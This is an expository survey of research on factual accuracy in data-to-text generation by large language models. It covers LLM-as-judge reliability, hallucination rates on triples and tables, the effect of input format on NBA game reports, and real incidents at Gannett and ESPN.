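*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 automatic methods with human ratings of whether a text matched its triples. It measured each method's correlation with the ratings, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. On 100 texts from a 2017 competition, the average of three LLM judges did best, at 0.635. On 100 newly made texts, BLEURT, a trained scoring model, did best, at 0.733, with the best LLM judge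 close behind. BLEU reached at most 0.400.

The researchers also tried removing the special characters from the triples to make them read more like ordinary text. The correlation for the three judges fell from 0.635 to 0.367 on the 2017 texts but hardly changed on the new ones. The researchers think that the models had seen the 2017 data in training, and that the new format obscured which inputs and texts belonged together. If so, the higher correlation came partly from memorization, and a judge's results on a public data set may not carry over to a company's private one.

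### Agreement on rankings and disagreement on counts

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used two stronger judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark errors in five kinds of text. The correlation between the judges was 0.955 for the average number of errors per system, 0.666 for individual texts and 0.582 for individual words.

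Averages hide disagreements about single texts. Correlation also doesn't measure whether judges find the same number of errors. If one judge found exactly half as many errors as another in every system's output, their correlation would still be 1.

Three of the researchers marked 240 of the texts themselves, and their counts show that this problem exists. The table gives the average number of errors marked per text, calculated from the published totals.

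| Kind of text | Researchers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Chart captions | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Phone descriptions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Descriptions of Wikidata entries | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Ice hockey reports | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

For weather, the correlation between GPT-5.1 and the researchers was 0.94, but GPT-5.1 marked nearly twice as many errors as they did. For ice hockey, it marked about half as many. These correlations cover only four systems, and the researchers picked the texts to include every kind of error, so the counts don't show how often errors normally occur. Still, the results suggest that a judge may be reliable for choosing the better of two systems but not for estimating how many errors either one makes.

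The kind of error also matters. Song and colleagues included a category for misleading statements, which resemble the context errors that every program missed in 2021. The two judges hardly agreed on which words were misleading (correlation 0.17). But the three researchers agreed on this category no better than chance, so there were no reliable human labels to compare the judges against.

### Low cost and shared blind spots

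The strongest argument for LLM judges is their low cost. Kasner and colleagues put the price of marking 1,000 texts at about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with o3-mini. Sedoc and colleagues spent under $60 on three commercial models to rate more than 11,000 texts. Long inputs and stronger judges raise the price. Song and colleagues spent about $500, partly because a single weather input ran to more than 3,000 tokens.

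At these prices, a researcher can check every text a system produces instead of a sample of 21 or 30. Checking more texts reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that always misses the same kind of error. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two models trained on much of the same text may both fail to flag the same plausible but false claim, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the claim is true.

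A judge given only the input data can label a claim about a player's earlier games "not checkable", but can't determine whether the claim is true. Marking words is also a poor way to record omissions, which leave no wrong words to mark, so Song and colleagues had the judges score how much important content each text covered.

Kasner and colleagues suggest that a model could mark the text first and a person could then correct the marks. In Laval's entry to the 2021 contest, the program alone found 50% of the errors, and only a third of its marks were right. With one annotator checking the report, 84% of the errors were found and 88% of the marks were right.

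## Large language models describing structured data, 2023 to 2026

A user can now paste a table into a general language model and ask for a forecast, a caption or a report. The model needs no training on paired data and texts, but facts it memorised during its general training may conflict with the data it is given. In 2024, small models still misstated the data in most of their texts. By 2026, the largest open-weight models made few errors when describing only a handful of facts.

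### Five tasks with fresh data

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested models on newly collected data because the models might have seen published test sets in training. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they ran a program they had written to collect data from public sources: weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, health statistics over time and entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test set had 100 inputs of each kind.

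Three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each wrote a text for every input from the same instructions. Each model had 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The study also included GPT-3.5, a closed model from OpenAI. One hundred crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, with one person per text in the main study, and GPT-4 marked the same texts separately.

The crowdworkers found at least one error in 86% of Llama 2's texts, 81% of Mistral's, 76% of Zephyr's and 61% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 marked errors in 94%, 93%, 89% and 76%, respectively. The table averages the crowdworkers' results for the three open models.

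| Task | Texts with an error | Errors per text | Contradictions per text | Inventions per text | Tokens per text | Errors per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 91% | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 164 | 4.7 |
| Chart captions | 86% | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 79 | 3.4 |
| Ice hockey reports | 84% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 80 | 2.9 |
| Descriptions of Wikidata entries | 73% | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 46 | 3.3 |
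| Phone descriptions | 69% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 126 | 1.5 |

(The total also includes misleading statements and other problems, such as irrelevant or repetitive text.)

The forecasts had the most contradictions. Their input was a five-day series of readings, which the researchers had to thin out to fit into the models' memory. The models seldom contradicted the Wikidata inputs, which had only two to ten properties each, but they often added to them. Given the entry for the company Driven Brands, two of the models wrote little more than that it was an American automotive services business, while Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters in Charlotte and four brand names.

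The hockey reports contained serious errors even though the data was simple. In one game, HC Norilsk beat Kristall Saratov 5–1. Llama 2 generated a report in which Saratov won "with a final score of 1-5". Mistral's report had Saratov winning 1–0 and, a few sentences later, Norilsk winning 3–1.

Some errors came from gaps in the data that a human writer would notice. When a wind speed had no unit, the models guessed one, so the researchers added units to every record where it made sense. They also tried putting a sample input into the prompt, but the models used names from the sample in texts about other inputs.

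Kasner and Dušek concluded that the models made too many errors for practical use without further training. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the figures are out of date.

### Why error shares and error rates don't compare

In the table, 73% of the descriptions of Wikidata entries and 69% of the descriptions of phones contained at least one error, but the Wikidata descriptions had more than twice as many errors per 100 tokens. The phone descriptions were nearly three times as long, so most of them contained an error despite the lower rate.

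If errors occurred at random at a rate of r per 100 words, the share of n-word texts with at least one error would be

share = 1 − e^(−rn/100)

At one error per 100 words, 22% of 25-word texts would contain at least one error, as would 63% of 100-word texts and 95% of 300-word texts. A system that writes single sentences can therefore have a much smaller share of faulty texts than one that writes full reports, even if both make errors at the same rate per word.

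Converting one measure into the other is also unreliable because errors cluster. The forecasts averaged 7.7 errors each. If those errors were spread at random, fewer than one forecast in a thousand would have none, but the crowdworkers marked no errors in 9% of them. Some forecasts may have been simpler than others, and some crowdworkers may have missed errors.

These problems make it hard to say whether the models of 2024 were better than the basketball networks described earlier. Those networks made about seven errors per 100 words, while the three open models made 3.2 per 100 tokens. The gap is smaller than it looks because a text usually has more tokens than words. The basketball annotators also checked real-world accuracy, while the crowdworkers checked fidelity to the input data. The crowdworkers would therefore count a correct statement about Driven Brands as an error if it came from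 Llama 2's training and wasn't in the data.

### Repairing the tables

Factual errors that seem to come from the model can start in the input. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, by Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, tested this on political tables from ToTTo, a dataset in which highlighted cells mark what the system should describe. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 model and read the texts each produced for 754 inputs. The smaller model made factual errors in 17% of its texts and the larger in 11%. The researchers then looked for faults in the inputs for the texts with errors.

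One input concerned a 1996 election to the US House of Representatives. The highlighted cells named the winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, and her opponent, Sprague Simonds, and gave his party and his 7.54% of the vote but not her 90%. From these cells, a version of Llama 2 wrote that Norton won with 7.54% and that Simonds received 22.38%, a number that isn't in the input. When the researchers added Norton's party and her share of the vote, the model got both figures right.

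Other repairs split cells that held several candidates' names, parties and votes, or replaced a "±" column heading with a description in words. Across all the faulty texts, repairs cut errors from 134 to 51 for the smaller T5 and from 95 to 41 for the larger one. The researchers also gave 40 of the hardest inputs to two sizes of Llama 2, which worked from instructions alone. Errors fell from 50 to 24 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 45 to 11 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

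This is good evidence that bad inputs cause errors, since the models stayed the same. It doesn't show how much repairs would help across a whole data set, because the researchers repaired only inputs on which T5 had already failed. Repairs also did little to reduce inventions. The two Llama 2 models made 12 before the repairs and 10 after, although they had been prompted to use only the table. Some texts that no longer contained errors now left out part of the data.

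Repairs also did not help with Joseph Haslet, who ran for governor in 1804 and 1807 and lost both times. His name was in the table's title, and every model wrote that he had won. The researchers noticed that models tended to favour whichever politician's name came first.

### What examples in the prompt teach

A user can also show a model a few finished examples before asking for a new text. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, found that on ToTTo this made the generated texts more like the human-written ones but less faithful to the table.

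The study focused mainly on diffusion language models, a newer type. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can take account of words on both sides of a gap. The main one was LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used BLEU to measure how similar the generated text was to the reference, and an inference model to estimate whether the table implied the text.

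With no examples in the prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU and 0.78 out of 1 on support from the table. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0 and support fell to 0.52. Further training on ToTTo had a similar effect. With one example, the further-trained version reached the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2, but its support was only 0.36, compared with 0.63 without that training. A likely reason is that ToTTo's human-written texts contain facts missing from the tables (source-reference divergence), so a model that imitates them learns to add facts.

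The researchers also judged 30 texts from each model by hand. They found 14 of LLaDA's faithful, but only 8 from the version with further training, which often swapped one name for another. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the automatic scores.

The study doesn't establish whether diffusion models are more faithful than ordinary ones, because the ordinary models it tested were much smaller. GPT-2, released in 2019, has about one-seventieth of LLaDA's parameters, and GPT-Neo has about one-sixth. GPT-2 drifted off the subject of the table in 12 of its 30 texts, which may have more to do with its size than with writing from left to right.

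### Nine open models in four languages

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), from Charles University in Prague, is the most thorough recent test of short inputs. The researchers started with questions about local Czech and Slovak matters that native speakers had written from Wikipedia. A language model turned each question and its answer into a set of one to nine triples. For most sets, the researchers then made a counterfactual version, with other real people, places or dates swapped in, and a fictional version, with invented names.

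Nine open models described each of 2,847 inputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language spoken in Germany by about 25,000 people. The prompt required them to use only the triples and to keep every number and date as given.

An LLM judge, Kimi K3, scored each of the 102,492 texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, where 5 means the text states everything in the triples and nothing else. The table gives average scores. The two large models have more than 100 billion parameters each, and the three small ones have up to about 3 billion.

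| Models | English | Czech or Slovak, matching the data | The other of these two languages | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Four medium-sized | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
| Three small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

Across all four languages, the large models averaged about 4.9 and the small ones about 3.8. That gap overstates how often the small models got facts wrong, because the judge gave a score of 1 to any text that was in the wrong language or merely repeated the triples. These two failures affected 36% of all Upper Sorbian texts and 0.1% of the English ones. Small models often couldn't write a sentence in Upper Sorbian, and without that language their average is 4.5.

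Any error lowers a text's score by at least one point, so the average scores also limit the share of texts in which the judge can have found errors. The large models' average of 4.97 in English means that the judge found errors in at most 3% of those texts. Qwen3.5 9B, which is close in size to the open models of 2024, averaged 4.84 over the four languages, so at most 16% of its texts can have had a marked error. In the 2024 study, crowdworkers found errors in 73% of the descriptions of Wikidata entries, the task most like this one. The data and the checkers were different, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

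Some of the remaining errors were subtle. Gemma 4 31B described a man as a neurologist when the data listed neurology as his field. Tiny Aya, a small model, wrote that Slovenia has 15 ministries when the data gave that number for Slovakia.

### Data that contradict what a model has learned

The altered triples in the Prague study tested how models handle data that contradict what they learned in training. A business may well need a system to report a figure that looks wrong because it is new, confidential or surprising. If the model replaces that figure with one from its training, the reader gets an error that looks plausible.

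When a counterfactual triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. The same model rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. Tiny Aya received a single triple giving "PIENAP" as the short name of Austria, and wrote that Austria was officially called the Republic of Austria and lay in the heart of Europe.

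Such cases were too rare to affect the averages much. Kochelka and colleagues compared the 912 factual sets with their altered versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Four medium-sized | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Three small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All nine | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

False data lowered scores by 0.05 points on average. With a different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the drop was 0.18 for the same texts. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek would have concluded that models struggle with data that contradict their memory.

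The researchers had good reason to trust Kimi more. They scored 540 texts themselves and used them to improve the judge's instructions, with DeepSeek as the test model. They then scored another 108 texts that they had not used to improve the instructions. Kimi's agreement with the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.71 on both sets, while DeepSeek's was 0.56 on the first and 0.35 on the second. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the researchers most, but it would have cost too much to run on every text.

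Even the 0.05 effect may be partly or wholly due to bias in the judge model, Kimi. It scored texts higher than the researchers did, by 0.35 points when the input was factual and by 0.16 when it was counterfactual. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the size of the effect.

The choice of obscure local facts may also have weakened the effect, since a fact that a model never learned can't influence its output. The researchers asked each model to classify inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model got 54% right and the small models 33% to 36%, compared with 33% for guessing. But the large models scored almost the same on inputs they had labelled false (4.92) as on those they had labelled true (4.94), so they usually repeated a statement even after labelling it false.

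Adding an instruction to treat every triple as correct, even if it seemed false, changed the average by only 0.01. For Llama 4 Scout, the model that had corrected the date of the battle, the average fell by 0.19.

Lango and Dušek (2025) found a much larger effect in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on the factual, counterfactual and fictional triples from the 2024 GEM competition. They compared it with BART, an older pretrained model fine-tuned on WebNLG, and with rule-based programs that other language models wrote. The table gives the share of texts in which an LLM judge found unsupported facts.

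| Writer | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| BART | 52.7% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Program by Qwen 2.5 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The programs are a useful control because they have no memory of the world. Their higher rates on counterfactual data must therefore come from the judge or from ordinary bugs. Llama 3.3's rate rose by 18 points and the programs' by about three, which suggests that most of Llama's rise was real. Llama 3.3 was the judge, though, so the exact figures are doubtful. The difference from the Prague result may also reflect better-known facts in the competition data or the newer models in the Prague study.

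Human ratings from the same competition show a smaller effect on omissions. *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters scored its system on whether it included all the facts, giving it 5.42 out of 7 on factual data and 5.21 on counterfactual data. In that system, one model ordered the triples before others wrote the sentences, and the ordering model sometimes dropped triples.

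One way to avoid such errors is to have language models write a program that generates the text, as in Lango and Dušek's study. One model designed the program, another wrote the code, and others tested it and reported faults. The programs averaged 168 lines and needed no language model to run. Six specialists found no unsupported facts in 100 of the programs' texts on WebNLG data, whereas 5% of Llama 3.3's texts and 40% of BART's contained major inventions. Two software engineers could find the line of code behind a given word in about ten seconds and usually fixed an omission within five minutes. Each program covers only the types of triple it was built for, and some failed on dates in an unfamiliar format.

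### True words and false statements

To describe triples, a model restates the facts it is given. Reports also need statements about many rows at once, and a model can get these wrong even when every name and number it uses appears in the table.

In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open models for 20 statements about each of 100 made-up tables, using words such as "all", "most" and "no". These words have exact meanings. For a group R and a property that the members of S have,

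"most R are S" is true if |R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

where the bars mean the number of members. In five rows from one of the tables, three patients are over 60 and one of the three smokes. "Most patients over 60 smoke" would be false for these rows, although every term in it comes from the table.

The models also wrote short programs to check the statements against the data. Depending on the model, between 99.5% and 100% of statements kept to the table's contents, but only 48.7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B were true. At least 90% were true for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI that work through a problem in steps before answering. The 48.7% is uncertain because a weak model may also write a faulty checking program. In a sample compared with human judgements, the checks by gpt-oss-120b agreed in 97.5% of cases.

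A fidelity check that looks only for unfamiliar names and numbers would pass nearly all of Llama's statements, including the false half.

### Longer inputs

The effect of length was small in the Prague study, where no input had more than nine triples.

| Model | 1 triple | 2–3 triples | 4–9 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.95 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.95 | 4.89 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.93 | 4.82 | 4.74 |
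| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| All nine models | 4.53 | 4.45 | 4.36 |

A model's score can fall on larger inputs even if its error rate per fact stays the same. Qwen3.5 122B lost 0.05 points on single triples and 0.19 on sets of four to nine. That is about four times the loss for at least four times as many facts, roughly what a constant error rate would produce.

*Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences* (Osuji, Mille and colleagues, 2025) used inputs of up to 69 triples about a single city or person. It compared six language models, a rule-based system and a human writer in English and Irish, on 21 inputs averaging 35 triples. The human took over an hour to write one text in both languages.

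Two LLM judges found that as the inputs grew, quality fell only slightly for the larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more for the smaller ones. The larger models were better at including all the facts in the input than at avoiding additions, meaning information that wasn't in it. Additions were the only measure on which the human writer and the rule-based system matched or beat them in both English and Irish. In Irish, GPT-4.1 did worse on additions than every other writer except a small model adapted for the language. GPT-4.1 and Claude also wrote much longer English texts than the human writer did from the same facts, averaging 279 and 315 words against 191.

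Claude 3.7 Sonnet both wrote texts and judged them. The judges rated the larger models' prose above the human writer's, which the researchers attributed to bias. In a basic test of the judges, the researchers cut 10%, 30% and 50% of the sentences from the human texts, and the completeness scores fell further with each larger cut. No person checked the scores, and 21 inputs are too few to measure a small decline.

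These studies suggest that large models now make very few errors when describing a handful of facts in a widely spoken language. Small models are nearly as accurate in English but fail in languages with little training text. Longer inputs lead to more errors per text, mostly additions in the larger models, and models also struggle with statements that require counting. Even the longest of these inputs are much shorter than the logs of whole basketball games that other researchers have given to language models.

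The evidence on the best closed models is less direct. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from 2025, and the Prague researchers used the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges. They also used DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview to generate text. It averaged 4.92 overall and 4.93 in Upper Sorbian, which left little room for a stronger model to do better on inputs this short.

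## Game reports by large language models, 2024 to 2026

The log of an NBA game is a much harder input than a handful of triples. It lists more than 450 plays in order, and a model writing a report has to pick out a few of them and get the players, the sequence and the score right. *Input Matters*, by Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, uses such logs to test whether the layout of the data affects how many errors a language model makes. It also includes the most detailed hand count so far of errors in game reports by language models.

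### One log in three layouts

The researchers picked 30 games from December 2024 and January 2025, balanced between close games and heavy defeats. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both came out before that season, so reports on these games could not have been in their training data. The prompt asked for exactly 450 words, based only on the data and built around the four most significant moments of each quarter. Each model wrote one report per game from each of the three layouts, for a total of 180 reports.

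| Layout | How it records a LeBron James three-pointer in overtime | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft", with the score 127–125 | 13,000 tokens |
| Rows | One row of a 13-column table, with separate cells for team, player, type of shot, outcome, distance and each team's score | 28,000 tokens |
| JSON | Much the same details in nested groups, with a label beside every value | 70,000 to 80,000 tokens |

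One of the researchers then marked the errors by hand and found 3,312. The table gives errors per 100 words, with the lowest and highest rates for a single report.

| Layout | Llama average | Llama range | Qwen average | Qwen range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 7.05 | 5.32–11.88 | 6.04 | 4.95–8.33 |
| Rows | 3.20 | 1.61–5.76 | 2.92 | 2.24–4.33 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 1.32–3.64 | 2.14 | 1.06–4.09 |

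Compared with plain text input, JSON input cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. For both models, even the worst report from JSON had a lower error rate than the best report from plain text. The difference between the two models was significant only with plain text.

At about 2.15 errors per 100 words, a 450-word report has roughly ten errors. A report of that length generated from plain text would have about 30. No report was free of errors, and even at the lowest rate in the table, a 450-word report would have about five. RotoWire's professional writers averaged 1.58 errors per report.

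### Why the layout matters

JSON input led to the fewest errors, although it was more than five times as long as the plain text. Most of the extra length is labels, which leave the model less to infer. In the plain text, one cell may hold the type of play, two players, the distance and the outcome, and the model has to separate them.

The plain text also gives only players' initials and surnames, while the other layouts give full names. This could explain some errors in a Qwen report on a Houston Rockets game, which credited baskets by Cam Whitmore and Fred VanVleet to Christian Wood and Frank Ntilikina, neither of whom played in the NBA that season. Each wrong name has the same first initial as the right one, so the model may have filled in "C." and "F." from its training data.

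The gap between plain text and the other layouts therefore combines the effects of full names, separate fields and clearer labels. The researchers also adjusted the prompt wording for each layout. The comparison of rows with JSON is cleaner because both have separate fields and full names. Their error rates differed by about one error per 100 words. A likely reason is that a row in a long table is far from its column headings, while JSON repeats the label next to each value.

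The paper concludes that layout explained over 80% of the variance in error rates. The figure behind this claim is a partial eta squared of 0.813, which measures something narrower. As *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains, plain eta squared divides the variation due to one factor by all the variation in a study. Partial eta squared leaves out the variation due to the other factors:

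partial η² = SS(layout) / [SS(layout) + SS(error)]

The published averages and standard deviations imply sums of squares (SS, a measure of variation) of about 645 for layout, 9 for the choice of model, 8 for the interaction between the two, and 148 for everything else. Partial eta squared is then 645/793, or 0.81, and plain eta squared is 645/810, or 0.80.

Partial eta squared is close to layout's share of all the variation only because the models performed so similarly. If the choice of model had mattered as much as the layout, partial eta squared would still be 0.81, but layout would account for only about 45% of the variation. The share also depends on which layouts the researchers chose. Without the plain-text layout, the same calculation gives a share of about 27%.

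### Wrong plays, wrong scores and wrong names

The researchers used the earlier basketball categories and split word errors into objective (checkable) and subjective (opinion) ones. The rates below are errors per 100 words, averaged over the three layouts.

| Category | Llama | Qwen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.82 | 0.93 | A free throw ties the game "at 130–129", when the score was 123–123 |
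| Word, objective | 1.35 | 1.25 | A turnover becomes a rebound |
| Name | 0.66 | 0.80 | LeBron James gets a teammate's baskets |
| Word, subjective | 0.31 | 0.61 | "Pivotal moment" |
| Context | 0.10 | 0.19 | Christian Wood scores for Houston |
| Not checkable | 0.05 | 0.04 | "Third straight victory" |

Number errors and objective word errors each made up about a third of the total. Most of the objective word errors swapped one event for another, such as two layups that became free throws and a jump shot that became a layup. One report generated from JSON had the Los Angeles Lakers tie a game with a three-pointer when they were two points behind, which is impossible. Another, generated from rows, gave James a double-double when he had a triple-double (ten or more in three statistics).

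These mistakes are smaller than those of the 2017 networks, which could get the winner wrong, but they are harder to notice. A reader who didn't watch the game has no reason to doubt that a shot was a layup. Reiter (2020) warned in *Accuracy errors go beyond getting facts wrong* that fixing simple factual mistakes would not be enough if accuracy mattered.

Llama may have made more number errors than Qwen partly because it gave more figures, around 8 to 12 per quarter against 5 or 6. Llama's reports had about 40 figures and 7.4 number errors each, and Qwen's had about 22 figures and 4.7 errors, so roughly one figure in five was wrong for both models. Llama also added up players' points despite an instruction in the prompt not to. In the Lakers' overtime game in Atlanta, it reported a combined 63 points for James and Anthony Davis, who had 77.

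Overall, Qwen made fewer errors per 100 words (3.82 against 4.29) but more per report (19.3 against 17.5), because it wrote longer reports.

### Comparison with the 2020 counts

The 2020 experiment found about seven errors per 100 words in reports by neural networks trained on RotoWire, which is close to Llama's rate on plain text and about three times its rate on JSON. The two experiments differ in too many ways to conclude from this that language models given a raw log were no better than the older networks.

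The networks worked from a box score, which already contains each player's totals, while the language models had to follow a game play by play. Describing a sequence of plays gives more chances for error than listing totals. The language models' reports were also longer, averaging 408 words for Llama and 505 for Qwen, compared with 289 for the networks. However, the networks often guessed at upcoming games, while the 2025 prompt told the language models not to include anything from outside the data.

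The counting method also changed. In 2020, three annotators checked each report against the real world, but in 2025 one person checked each report against the log. A second annotator independently marked nine of the 2025 reports. Together they found 188 errors in those nine and agreed on 151. They agreed on 108 of 112 number errors but only 4 of 13 subjective word errors, so one person's count is less certain for subjective words than for numbers. Removing the subjective errors would lower the 2025 rates but would not change the order of the layouts.

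### Adding up the points

The logs in the Aberdeen experiment showed the running score after each scoring play, so a model could copy the score at the end of a quarter. In *When Reasoning Meets Information Aggregation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) gave six language models ESPN's descriptions of the plays in one quarter of an NBA game and asked for each team's points. The models had to work out the score themselves by recognising which plays scored, how many points each was worth and which team the player belonged to. The researchers used single quarters because the models did poorly on full games.

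They also split the quarter into batches and used ordinary code to add up the results. The table shows how often the model got a team's total exactly right.

| Model | Whole quarter at once | Batches of 10 plays | One play at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.2% | 84.2% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 88.6% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 17.5% | 80.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 64.4% | 48.3% |
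| Llama 3 8B | 4.4% | 33.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 44.4% | 14.6% |

Splitting the quarter helped every model, which suggests that they understood most plays but lost count over a long list. But giving them one play at a time worked worse than giving them ten. Hu and colleagues found that the instructions then outweighed the small amount of data, and the models, especially the smaller Llama, made up scores.

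Small error rates also add up over a quarter, which has about 117 plays, or 12 batches of ten. If mistakes are independent and never cancel out, GPT-4o's 88.6% accuracy on totals with batches of ten corresponds to about 99% accuracy per batch, and its 72.8% with single plays corresponds to about 99.7% per play.

Hu and colleagues also used a more lenient score, with partial credit for near misses. For a tolerance of T points it is

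score = Σ pₜ × (1 − t/T)

where pₜ is the share of totals that are off by exactly t points, for t from 0 to T. With T = 10, a total that is two points off gets 0.8. On whole quarters, GPT-4o's score rose from 45.5 to 86.7, so its wrong totals missed by about two and a half points on average. That may be good enough for some kinds of analysis. In a game report, a quarter score that is two points off is still false, and it looks perfectly normal.

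The researchers then generated artificial games, which no model could have seen in training. Accuracy on whole quarters fell to 54.6% for Claude 3 Opus and 37.9% for GPT-4o. Familiarity with real games may have helped the models, but the artificial logs also used more varied wording, so the cause of the drop isn't clear.

These results date from spring 2024, and much stronger models have replaced all six.

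### The newest models

Nobody appears to have published a hand count of errors in game reports by the models of 2026. *Input Matters*, presented as a conference poster in June 2026, covered the same two models from 2024. Kochelka and colleagues' test of newer models is encouraging. The judge found made-up information in no more than 0.7% of texts by the large models, whether the models took the data to be true or false. But the test covered only short inputs, and a log of 450 plays contains far more details that a model could confuse.

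In *BasketTactics* (2026), people scored models' answers about basketball tactics against a set of criteria. For answers that looked back at a play, GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 12.9 out of 20 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B averaged 7.9. One criterion is whether an answer separates observed facts from assumptions, but the totals also reflect the quality of the analysis, so they can't be converted into errors per 100 words.

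The lack of a recent error count matters because language models now write about live games for the public. In March 2026, Major League Baseball added notes by Google's Gemini, based on the league's historical statistics, to its Gameday app. At first, about one note appeared per inning or half-inning. Sports AI Radar's *MLB adds Gemini-powered 'Scout Insights' commentary to Gameday* (2026) lists no results for the feature, including no error rate. Writing a short note from official data is easier than writing a full report, but fans have no published figure for judging the notes' accuracy.

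### What went wrong at Gannett and ESPN

News organisations automated sports reports before language models could write them well. In August 2023, the American newspaper chain Gannett published high school sports stories generated by a system called LedeAI. One story in the Columbus Dispatch, about a boys' soccer match, contained the label "WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT" instead of the winning team's mascot, according to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*. Readers also mocked the repetitive wording. Gannett paused the system in all its local markets.

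LedeAI was a template system, although the press called its errors an AI failure. Its co-founder Jay Allred said in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that people had written every sentence in its database. The program sorted games into types, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and filled in a matching template. Allred blamed the unfilled labels and some duplicate opening paragraphs on bugs in custom code for Gannett. A person had also written the much-ridiculed phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind", which had been in the database for years.

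The Gannett fault was therefore a broken template, and the reported complaints concerned missing details and clumsy prose more than false results. The system could still have published false facts, because its scores came from a service that often relies on fans to enter them, and a wrong score would have gone straight into the story.

In September 2024, ESPN began publishing AI-generated game reports on the National Women's Soccer League and the Premier Lacrosse League. A human editor was to review each one, according to Front Office Sports' *ESPN Defends AI Game Coverage Amid Backlash*. Within days, a 215-word report on the San Diego Wave's 4–1 loss to the North Carolina Courage did not mention that it was Alex Morgan's last professional match. Morgan, a two-time World Cup winner, had left the field in tears as the crowd chanted her name.

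ESPN's generated report on Alex Morgan's farewell match left her out, and ESPN added her the next morning. Awful Announcing (2024), a site that covers sports media, acknowledged that everything in the original report could be called accurate. The match statistics would show Morgan coming off early but not why it mattered, so a system working from them alone could be faithful to its data and still miss the story. The editor should have caught the omission. Human-written accounts also differed on how long she played. Awful Announcing had 15 minutes, while ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500* had 13.

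Before the 2024 Olympics, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, mistook the 28–28 score after the first quarter of a basketball game between the United States and Serbia for the final result. The Americans won 105–79. Grok was summarising news on X, not writing from a table, but a data-to-text system could make the same error of giving a real number the wrong label.

### How much these errors matter

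Sports errors arguably matter little because a misreported layup hurts nobody and the official statistics are easy to find. Fans also notice mistakes quickly. Readers exposed the Gannett stories within weeks, and ESPN corrected its report in about twelve hours. Awful Announcing called the Grok error relatively mild because most people would know that a final score of 28–28 was absurdly low. Automated reports may also be the only coverage a game gets. Allred's ten-person newsroom in Ohio had more than 20 high schools in its area, and editors could phone coaches to add to the automatic drafts.

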